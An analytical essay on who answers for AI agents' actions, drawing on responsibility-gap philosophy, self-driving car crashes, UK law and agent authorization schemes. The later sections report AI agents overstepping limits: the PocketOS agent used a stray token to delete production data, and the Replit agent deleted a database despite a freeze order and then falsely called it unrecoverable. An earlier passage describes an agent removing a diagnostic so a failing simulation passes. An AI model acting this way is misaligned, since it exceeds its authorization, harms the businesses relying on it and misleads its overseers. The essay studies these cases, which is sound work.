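# Accountability for autonomous AI actions: who authorizes outcomes and who remains in control

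## What it means to answer for a machine's actions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. The people who set one to work choose its goal and tools, but usually not the steps. If one of those steps does harm, the questions of accountability are who has to explain it, who has to pay for it, and whom others may fairly blame. Lawyers have long dealt with harm done by employees, animals and defective products, and engineers have long dealt with accidents in highly automated plants and aircraft. Philosophers took up machines that learn after 2004, when Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that such machines could cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

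An invented case shows how many things "responsible" can mean. A software firm rents its servers from a cloud provider, and its finance director wants to cut the monthly bill by a fifth. An engineer tells an AI agent to switch off machines that nobody is using, and gives it an administrator's password because setting up narrower permissions would have taken an afternoon. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the agent finds a server that has handled almost no traffic for three weeks and shuts it down. The server runs the month-end payroll for one of the firm's customers, and four hundred people get their wages late. An operator on the night shift could have stopped the agent, and an alert did appear on the operator's screen among sixty others.

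The agent had access to the payroll server, meaning the technical ability to switch it off. Authorization, by contrast, is permission for a particular action or range of actions from someone entitled to give it. The finance director could authorize savings and the engineer could authorize the removal of idle machines, but only the customer could have agreed to lose its payroll. The engineer might argue that the server looked idle and so fell within the instruction. That is debatable, but the agent's access to the server doesn't settle it. Control is the practical power to direct, change or stop what a system does while that still makes a difference. The operator had a little control for a few minutes. The engineer had far more on Friday afternoon, and the company that sold the agent had control some months earlier, when it decided whether the product should ask before switching anything off.

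Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or be punished. It falls on the firm, because its contract promised a working service whether or not anyone there did anything wrong. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise, usually because one knew enough and had enough control. The engineer is the most likely candidate because of the password. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify an outcome to someone who can impose consequences. Here it may fall on a head of operations who had never heard of the agent before Monday and now has to answer to a customer that can leave.

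The agent holds only the access. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes a case similar to the payroll one. An agent assigned to rescue a failing physics simulation can make the run finish by loosening a tolerance or by removing the diagnostic that would reveal a physical error. A scientist who knowingly did that would be risking a career, which the agent does not have. Engineers can retrain the agent or turn it off, but the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it, a mismatch that DeBardeleben calls accountability asymmetry. Calling the system "autonomous" can hide this mismatch. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, note that engineers use the word for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while moral philosophers after Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral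 law. Blaming a failure on the system's "autonomous behavior" confuses the two senses and overlooks the people who set the permissions and approved the deployment.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias considers the responsibility of the manufacturer, the programmer and the operator, leaving aside the machine's own standing. The argument starts from the premise that it is just to hold a person responsible only if others can show that the person had control, which means knowing the particular facts and being free to choose among alternative actions in light of them. With ordinary machines, control passes from maker to user through the operating manual, which lists what the machine will do. An operator who uses the machine accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. For example, someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the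 maker is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

Sometimes nobody meets the condition. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio during a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society absorbs the loss through means such as taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents.

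Now suppose the vehicle learns. It stores pictures of the terrain it has covered, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses them to steer. It falls into a hole again, though the operator gave no command and the programmer wrote a sound algorithm. The choice that led to the fall rested partly on data the vehicle gathered after landing. The same problem arises with an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. Its maker could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait, so Matthias concludes that the maker cannot justly be blamed for it.

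On this account, these cases are more than bad luck because of the way people build such systems. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every line and can find and correct every mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so its makers can find out how it behaves only by testing it. A system that uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, may keep learning while in use. It has to make mistakes in order to improve, and its maker has to permit them. An agent acts where its maker may not see what it does until much later. Human supervision does not restore control if the machine has more information than the supervisor or works too fast to follow. Matthias gives the example of a program for diagnosing lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. An expert could check each diagnosis, but the program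 is needed only where no expert is available.

For a growing class of harms, nobody had enough control to deserve blame. Society can either refuse to use learning machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Most agents built on language models do not rewrite their own weights while they work, so the learning elevator is an imperfect model for them, but the problems of opacity and distance remain. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the responsibility gap to such agents on the ground that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. But Matthias did not require complete control, and nobody has it over a dog or a new employee. The argument needs the premise that nobody had *enough* control, which looks false in the payroll case because the engineer had enough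 on Friday.

### Replies to the gap

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts the literature into fatalists, who hold that the gap cannot be closed, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle it, and places various constructive proposals between them. It counts Matthias among the fatalists. That label is a little harsh, since his paper ends by calling for new moral practice and legislation.

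The most direct reason to hold someone responsible for a machine's actions is that someone chose to use it. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks. When it injures bystanders, its unpredictability does not excuse her, because she should have considered it. Carelessness and malice therefore remain blameworthy, and a responsibility gap can arise only where people took proper care and nobody is responsible because the system is autonomous. Königs argues that those who believe in the gap have not identified any human conduct that would deserve blame if an ordinary machine did the damage but not if an autonomous one did.

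This challenge is hard to meet. Suppose the engineer had limited the password, watched two weeks of trial runs and required the agent to ask before it touched any customer's machine, but the payroll server was missing from the customer list through nobody's fault. The engineer would seem blameless, but so would a careful engineer whose ordinary ten-line script had shut down the same server. The learning elevator is a better candidate, since its maker sells it knowing that it will sometimes err, but Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker might have to answer for selling it without a proper warning.

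Other writers go further than Königs, who leaves open that gaps exist. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that they do. They argue that a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others behind the machine, and that the concern should be whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any accountability gap from military AI to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, finds an abundance of responsible people where others see none. On that view, the problem in the payroll server case is how to divide responsibility among the director, the engineer, the operator and the vendor. Philosophers call this old difficulty the problem of many hands, and it arises in any large organization, with or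 without AI.

A different reply is that people can accept responsibility in advance. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons are impermissible because a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths. He held that programmers and commanders cannot fairly be blamed for a robot that makes its own decisions, and that punishing a robot is pointless because it cannot suffer. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013), Champagne and Tonkens grant all of this but propose that a person of high rank could sign what they call a blank check, accepting blame and punishment for whatever the robots do as a condition of holding office. A ship's captain already accepts similar responsibility for the officers on board. If nobody will sign, they argue, the army should not deploy the robots.

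A signature does not change whether a commander is to blame, because blame depends on whether the commander took reasonable care. It can plausibly create a duty to explain, apologize and put things right. Kiener (2025) has since developed a book-length account of this kind of duty under the name "strict moral answerability". The duty amounts to accountability without blame, which is probably as much as an organization can arrange beforehand. The person who signs must also do so freely and with full information, as Champagne and Tonkens insist, and a junior manager whose job depends on signing does not obviously meet that standard.

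Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, so the conclusion that nobody can fairly be blamed implies that nobody is liable. Königs argues that a person may owe compensation for damage without deserving blame for it, and that what the law requires is a separate question from both. The software firm has to compensate its customer under the contract whatever philosophers decide about the engineer. This removes much of the practical worry, but only the worry about who pays. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) cites a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles that divides the problem into five gaps. After a harm there may be nobody to give a public account, nobody to blame or nobody to pay; beforehand there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it, or nobody disposed to take such a duty seriously. Compensation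 fills only the gap about payment. Liability can also help with prevention, though DeBardeleben notes that it affects the agent only through what the organization does. Liability remains mainly "a postmortem fact" unless the prospect of paying has led the firm to set limits, require approvals and keep records before the agent acts.

Perhaps some responsibility gaps do not matter much. Königs argues that if they excuse only people who took care, then blame, damages and punishment still deter the careless, so gaps need not remove the incentive to be careful. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, answers that a gap that troubles no one makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Königs had already allowed that one could define a gap as something troubling, in which case he would say that there are no gaps.

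Danaher has a more interesting reason for tolerance, which is that machines can make tragic choices without suffering as people do. In a tragic choice, obligations conflict and any decision leaves a real wrong behind, as when a doctor has two dying patients and time to save one. Whoever decides will carry guilt and may be blamed either way. Danaher proposes handing some such choices to machines and accepting that no one is then responsible for the outcome, with social insurance for anyone who suffers unexpected harm. One objection is that companies would pass ordinary decisions through machines to escape blame. Danaher takes this seriously and would allow the handover only for truly tragic choices, which would exclude cutting a cloud bill, and only with a reliable system and after open deliberation about whether to delegate at all.

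These replies leave room for a narrow gap, where a system that careful people had good reason to use causes harm they could not have foreseen. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and should be replaced with two, one for gaps in knowledge and one for misaligned control. Whichever terms are right, somebody usually did have control at some point, and accountability can still go wrong in at least two ways.

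### Crumple zones and sinks

A moral crumple zone is the position of a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator. Newspapers blamed human error for the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, although the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank and managers had let a known fault in the pipes persist for weeks. Elish saw the same pattern forming around the safety driver of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. In the payroll case, the obvious person to take the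 blame is the night operator, who had sixty alerts on the screen.

An accountability sink is an arrangement that breaks the link between the people who make decisions and the people who live with the results. Dan Davies, an author and former investment bank analyst, introduced the term in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). A rule book or a computer system can serve as a sink. The customer calls to complain, and a clerk explains that the cost software switched the server off and that nobody in the support department can change its settings. Even if this is true, the complaint never reaches the engineer or the finance director, so neither learns from it. In a moral crumple zone, the complaint does reach a person, but the wrong one.

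Four questions help to separate these issues in a real case. Who authorized the action, as distinct from making it possible? Who could have directed or stopped it, and when? Who knew what the system was doing, or kept a record from which others could find out? Who answered for it afterwards, by explaining, paying or losing something? In the payroll server case, nobody with the right to authorize the action did so. The engineer could have directed or stopped it on Friday, and the operator barely could have on Saturday. Nobody knew at the time what the agent was doing, though its log held every step. A head of operations who had not known that the agent existed answered for it afterwards.

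## Self-driving cars: from the blamed safety driver to the company that answers

The Uber car that Elish wrote about struck Elaine Herzberg at 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted the Volvo SUV with experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault, reconstructed the crash second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

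### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet ahead, and the software classified her as a vehicle. It then changed the label repeatedly among vehicle, bicycle and "other", which meant an unknown object, but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software predicted an object's path by combining its recent positions with a typical goal for that kind of object, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the recent positions, and it assumed unknown objects were stationary. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or traveling along the neighboring lane. Uber's engineers had not assigned the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside crosswalks, although the company trained its operators to expect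 jaywalkers.

The software did not locate Herzberg squarely in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to apply. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, partly in case of a false alarm and partly to let the operator take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Because braking that hard could not prevent this collision, the software planned a gentle slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

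The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had it switch off whenever the experimental software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was testing its own system, but a British laboratory's track test with a dummy and a bicycle supported the finding. After the crash, Uber's engineers moved their radars to another frequency and left Volvo's system on.

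Vasquez had put a phone at the bottom of the center console before setting out, and her account with a video service streamed a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she looked down there about a third of the time. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering and prevent the crash. Accounts of what she was looking at differ, but in all of them her eyes were off the road. She told investigators in 2018 that she was attending to the car's tablet, but its records showed no activity at the time. Her lawyers later said, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported, that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging program on a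 second phone on her knee.

The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's safety management as a contributing factor. Uber's self-driving division employed more than a thousand people but had no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, although he lacked experience in safety management. Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to log what the software did. Uber then gave both tasks to one operator with a tablet. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely watched the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the footage of Vasquez, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

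Some people at Uber knew of the danger. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes leaders pressing staff to "crush miles" and a trainer whose colleagues were uneasy about sending operators out alone. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in the self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers urging them to bring back the second operator and cut the number of cars. Uber says cost played no part in its decision to use one operator.

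### One prosecution

Prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to a neighboring county to avoid a conflict of interest. Polk (2019), the county attorney there, replied in March 2019 that she had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, and the NTSB did not publish its findings on Uber's safety culture until eight months later. Arizona had hardly any testing rules for Uber to break, which may have influenced her decision, though that is a guess. She suggested that the police hire an expert to establish what the safety driver should have seen, and sent the case back.

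A Maricopa grand jury indicted Vasquez in 2020 for negligent homicide, which could have meant four to eight years in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, after which the court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanor. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge, according to Newsday. Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, argued that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time. 12News reported that he said everyone involved shared responsibility, including the state, Uber, his client and Herzberg.

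Uber faced other consequences. It settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, and with her parents and son some months later. Arizona's governor suspended its testing, and the company closed its Tempe operation and laid off the staff, including Vasquez. But according to Wired, investors put $1 billion into the self-driving division the month after prosecutors cleared Uber.

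Vasquez was less clearly a moral crumple zone than the outcome suggests. Elish meant the term for people with little control, and Vasquez had a good deal. She could have taken over by touching the brake, and she had only the road to watch, while the night operator in the payroll case had sixty alerts to sort through. Her training covered jaywalkers, and she knew that Uber banned phones. She put hers in the console before the drive began, so her mind wandering during the drive doesn't explain why it was there. Flavio Beltran, an operator whom Uber had fired for taking a photograph on duty, told Wired that what she did was far worse than his own lapse.

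On the other side, a large body of research shows that people who supervise machines tend to stop paying attention, especially when the machine works well. Psychologists call this automation complacency, and the NTSB itself described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of it. She had completed this loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had caught 18 operators using phones in the eleven months to February 2018. It had nevertheless removed the second operator and disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, either of which might have made up for an inattentive driver. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, argues that the board contradicted its own analysis by documenting how badly people supervise automation and then naming the supervisor as the cause.

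That criticism goes a little too far. A lapse can be predictable across a workforce and still be a choice by the person who commits it. With 254 operators in Tempe, Uber should have expected some to use their phones. That is a reason to blame Uber, but only a partial excuse for Vasquez. She was at fault, so she doesn't strictly fit Elish's definition. The way blame was divided does fit it, because she faced the public and the criminal courts alone, and nobody who made her the last safeguard was charged.

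### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault by percentages, as one in Miami did in August 2025 over a fatal crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

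Jurors found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately, responsible for the rest. They awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Those sums cover only Tesla's third of the losses, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had argued that McGee alone was at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, replied that the name Autopilot itself showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

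Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Its supporters filed their briefs on July 9. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company cannot deserve punishment when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This doesn't follow, because punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and the jury's percentages measure only each party's share in causing the harm. A company that was a third responsible for a crash could still have behaved badly enough to be punished. Whether Tesla did is a fair question for the appeal. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that Florida, joined by Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive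 award to three times the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, on its page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), objects that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The page still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

McGee and Vasquez made much the same mistake. The companies fared differently partly because Uber settled at once, so no jury decided its percentage of the fault.

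### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The case against Vasquez took five years to resolve, and litigation against Tesla is still open more than seven years after the Key Largo crash. With the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, Britain's Parliament tried to settle who is responsible before anyone is hurt. Under the Act, a car may drive itself only after the government has authorized it, on evidence that it is at least as safe as a careful human driver. Each authorized car must have an authorized self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer, which answers for the way the car drives. The entity is named on a public register, as the law firm SHMA explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

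The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" when an authorized feature is engaged and they are in a position to control the car but are not doing so. With some exceptions, a user-in-charge commits no offense arising from the way the car drives. The law otherwise treats them as a driver, with the usual duties over matters such as insurance and roadworthiness. Some vehicles, such as driverless taxis and unoccupied delivery vans, will have nobody in charge. These need a licensed operator to oversee them, in addition to a self-driving entity.

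Prosecutors will not charge a manufacturer with careless driving each time its car drives carelessly, so SHMA's description of the self-driving entity as "primarily responsible for the offences" could mislead. Instead, regulators can fine the company, order it to make changes or withdraw the authorization. The government can also order it to compensate road users for losses and even for "annoyance", according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* by CMS, another law firm. Under a 2018 Act, injured people claim from the car's insurer without having to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

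Responsibility has to move from the company to the person when the car hands back control. The car first issues a "transition demand", a warning that the user-in-charge must take over within a set period. The period has to be long enough for the person to get ready, and the car has to keep driving safely until it ends. The person keeps their immunity until they take control or the time runs out. If they haven't taken over by then, the car must still respond safely, perhaps by stopping, but the person is now answerable as a driver.

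Suppose a woman drives to the motorway, switches on an authorized self-driving feature and starts reading a report. The car drifts across a lane and knocks down a motorcyclist. She is the user-in-charge, so she has not committed careless driving. Her insurer compensates the motorcyclist, and the self-driving entity has to explain the drift to the regulator.

At 8:30 the car approaches roadworks that it can't handle and gives her thirty seconds to take over. Ten seconds later, while she is putting the report away, it clips a van. She still has her immunity, because the thirty seconds aren't up and the car is still driving. If she had grabbed the wheel just before the collision, she would have become the driver, but the law gives some protection to a person who takes over in a dangerous situation the car created and drives as well as anyone reasonably could.

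Suppose she ignores the warning and keeps reading. After thirty-five seconds the car swerves as it slows and hits a barrier. Her immunity has lapsed, so the police can treat her as the driver even though she never touched the wheel. If she had instead taken over in time and then hit the barrier while feeling around for her phone, she would have committed an ordinary driving offense, and the self-driving entity would be accountable only if the handover had been faulty.

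Such a deadline is much fairer than the warning Vasquez got, which was a sound 0.2 seconds before impact. It doesn't eliminate automation complacency, since someone absorbed in a report for twenty minutes may need a while to understand the traffic, but it requires the company to allow for that when designing the car. The Act would not have helped either American driver. Uber's Volvo was an experimental car and Autopilot is a driver-assistance feature, so neither would have been an authorized automated vehicle, and Vasquez and McGee would both still have legally been the drivers. The same is true of a safety driver in a British trial. The Act is relevant to Tesla's marketing, though, because it makes it an offense to market driver assistance misleadingly as self-driving, as Carrilho notes in *UK Automated Vehicles Act*.

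The immunity does not yet protect anyone. The government planned to implement the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* in 2026, but in 2025 it postponed this to late 2027. The 2018 insurance rules are in force, but much of the detail under the newer Act depends on secondary legislation, which Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) described in February as still to come. Meanwhile, the government is encouraging trials.

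### Ticketing a car with no driver

The United States has no national equivalent. The states make the traffic rules, and many of these are written for cars with drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn, but they could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 1, 2026, under California's Assembly Bill 1777, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department can restrict or suspend the company's permit, though the notice itself is not a fine.

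Arizona and Texas assign responsibility more directly. Texas traffic law treats the owner of the driving system as the car's operator. Arizona's governor signed an order 17 days before the Tempe crash under which a company running a car with nobody inside could receive an ordinary traffic citation. The legislature later passed a similar law. The requirements for empty cars did not apply to Uber's Volvo because Vasquez was in it.

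### Why the scheme is hard to copy for AI agents

The firm in the payroll case could not look up an authorized entity for its agent and leave the rest to an insurer. If the British scheme works, it is because driving is a defined task. A regulator can ask whether a car drives as safely as a careful person and can restrict it to certain roads. Even so, Uber's cars had covered the Tempe test route, an 11-mile loop, about 50,000 times, and the software still could not cope with someone crossing between intersections. A general agent may switch off servers and book flights on the same day. No single standard of careful human conduct covers all of that, and the public would learn very little from an authorization to do whatever the user asks.

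Licensing also requires a distinct object to license. A car has a number plate, and one company vouches for the whole vehicle before it goes on the road. An AI agent may combine one company's model with another's tools and a customer's instructions and password, and the customer can change the combination at any time. Each company could reasonably refuse to vouch for the others' parts.

Drivers already had to carry insurance before cars could steer themselves, so Parliament only had to extend a system in which insurers pay the victim first and dispute fault later. Most businesses that deploy AI agents have no comparable duty to insure. Insurers would also struggle to price this cover, because they have far less claims history for agents than for cars, and one faulty update could cause losses for thousands of customers at once.

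The handover rule might apply to AI agents more readily than the rest of the British scheme. Agents often stop to ask a person for approval, and whoever clicks "yes" may have had a few seconds to judge the result of an hour's work. By analogy with the transition period, the company would stay responsible until it had given that person enough time and information to decide. The analogy is imperfect because a car can usually pull over while it waits, whereas an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had continued. A narrow agent that only pays invoices up to a fixed sum would be a more promising candidate for the full scheme, because a regulator could test it and an insurer could cap the loss.

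## The deleted database: having access is not being authorized

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental businesses. PocketOS set the agent to work, Cursor sold the programming tool it ran in, Anthropic made the underlying model (Claude Opus 4.6), and the cloud provider Railway stored the data. None of these four companies had agreed beforehand to answer for what the agent did, unlike the company behind an authorized self-driving car in Britain.

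### Nine seconds

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. In a file unrelated to the task, it found an API token, a string of characters that lets a program give commands to an online service. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it used the token to send Railway a command to delete a storage volume, and the deletion took nine seconds.

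The volume held PocketOS's live customer data. Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, car rental businesses no longer had any record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

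Railway had recovered the data by Sunday. Its founder, Jake Cooper, said the work took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway keeps a second set of backups offsite in case of disasters, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen. By Crane's account, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible more than 30 hours after the deletion. Much of the weekend's harm therefore came from people not knowing that the data still existed.

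Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and added, "I violated every principle I was given." This is weak evidence of what went wrong. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems generate text from patterns and can be sycophantic, and Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself. The confession is also too sweeping. It quotes one rule against guessing and another against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the second rule's wording does not cover deleting a cloud volume. The deletion command is not in doubt, because Railway published it as well.

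### What each company had allowed

PocketOS had permitted the agent to work on staging, under project rules that Crane says were meant to keep it from doing damage. The company had also left a token on disk that could delete anything in its Railway account. Crane writes that he would never have stored the token if he had known this, and that Railway gave no warning when he created it. In sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, another customer wrote that others should be fine if they didn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did".

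Crane mostly blames the vendors. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands that might destroy production systems, and it recommended human approval for privileged operations, but nothing interrupted the agent. He thinks Railway did worse, because its system deleted a live volume on a single command without requiring confirmation. In a statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully empowered token, which puts the fault on both the customer and the software. ABC also asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its report included no response from either. Crane put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility.

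In Railway's own analysis, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab concedes more than Cooper did. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to API deletions.

The two companies also disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but admits that the easiest path through Railway's menus produced the broadest kind. Both may be partly right. A token limited to staging would have kept the agent away from live data. But Crane needed a token for managing domains, presumably including the live ones, and apart from a login scheme for outside apps, no option on Abdelwahab's list permits domain changes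 without also permitting volume deletion.

Nobody could have stopped the agent during those nine seconds, but beforehand PocketOS could have kept the token out of reach, Cursor could have made the tool stop and ask for approval, and Railway could have delayed the deletion. Because they had that much control in advance, the dispute is over how to share the blame, and this is not the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described. Crane was the first to answer for the deletion, to customers who had chosen PocketOS and had probably never heard of the other three.

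Landes's *'I Violated Every Principle'* cites a similar, earlier deletion at Replit, a company that hosts software and sells an agent to write it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application there and had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. The agent deleted his production database anyway, then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. The Replit agent already had access to the live database as part of the service, so it did not have to find a stray key. Replit supplied both the agent and the hosting, so it had no other vendor to blame, which may be one reason the apology came so quickly.

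### What a valid key proves

Abdelwahab sums up Railway's rule as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs", where a mutation is a command that changes something. Railway's computers could check that the token was genuine and covered the volume, but they had no information about what Crane wanted. That was tolerable when the commands came from people, who usually know why they are deleting something, or from scripts, which do the same thing every time. An agent chooses its own steps, so it may send a command the owner hasn't thought of.

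The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its job requires. It would have worked at PocketOS, because a token that could only edit domains could not have deleted data. But it does not help when the job itself requires dangerous access. An agent that clears out old test volumes needs a token that can delete volumes, and the same token would let it delete the wrong one.

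In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) trace the difficulty to tokens whose contents are fixed when they are issued, while agents come up with actions nobody listed in advance and may pass work on to other agents. Ibrahim and Li propose treating each delegation as a contract with conditions that the system checks at the moment of action. An agent might have permission to edit proposals but not budgets, or permission that expires after ten seconds. It could not pass on more authority than it had.

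An approval can also become invalid before the agent acts on it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a trading agent whose approved order is waiting in a queue. New evidence about the market then leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. The agent, its credentials and the written policy haven't changed, but carrying out the order would now exceed the agent's authority. Shajari's system gives each approval a version number and rejects the order if the number is out of date. Shajari has tested the system only with a simulated broker.

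Shajari also explains why companies got by for so long with crude access rules. Employees often have access to far more than they should use, but professional judgment, supervision and the fear of losing their jobs hold them back. With an agent, more of the restraint has to come from the system around it.

### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, try to define what a system would have to check besides the key. Their "delegation envelope" is the set of actions that an agent may take without asking, because someone has approved the rule that covers them. An action must pass four tests to fall inside it:

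- Semantic: the action is part of what the user actually asked for.
- Evidentiary: it rests on information that is current and that the agent may use.
- Procedural: the agent is using a permitted method, with any required checks and a way to undo the action.
- Institutional: whoever stands behind the action has the authority to order it.

They give the example of an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200. For anything else, such as an international flight, it has to ask.

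An agent can rarely be certain that an action passes all four tests, so Armesto and Kolb replace certainty with a probability. An action *a* is authorized if

Pr(all four tests hold) ≥ α(R(*a*))

where R(*a*) is a score for how severe the action is and α is the confidence required, which never falls as severity rises. Inside the envelope the agent acts, at the boundary it asks, and outside it escalates the matter or does nothing.

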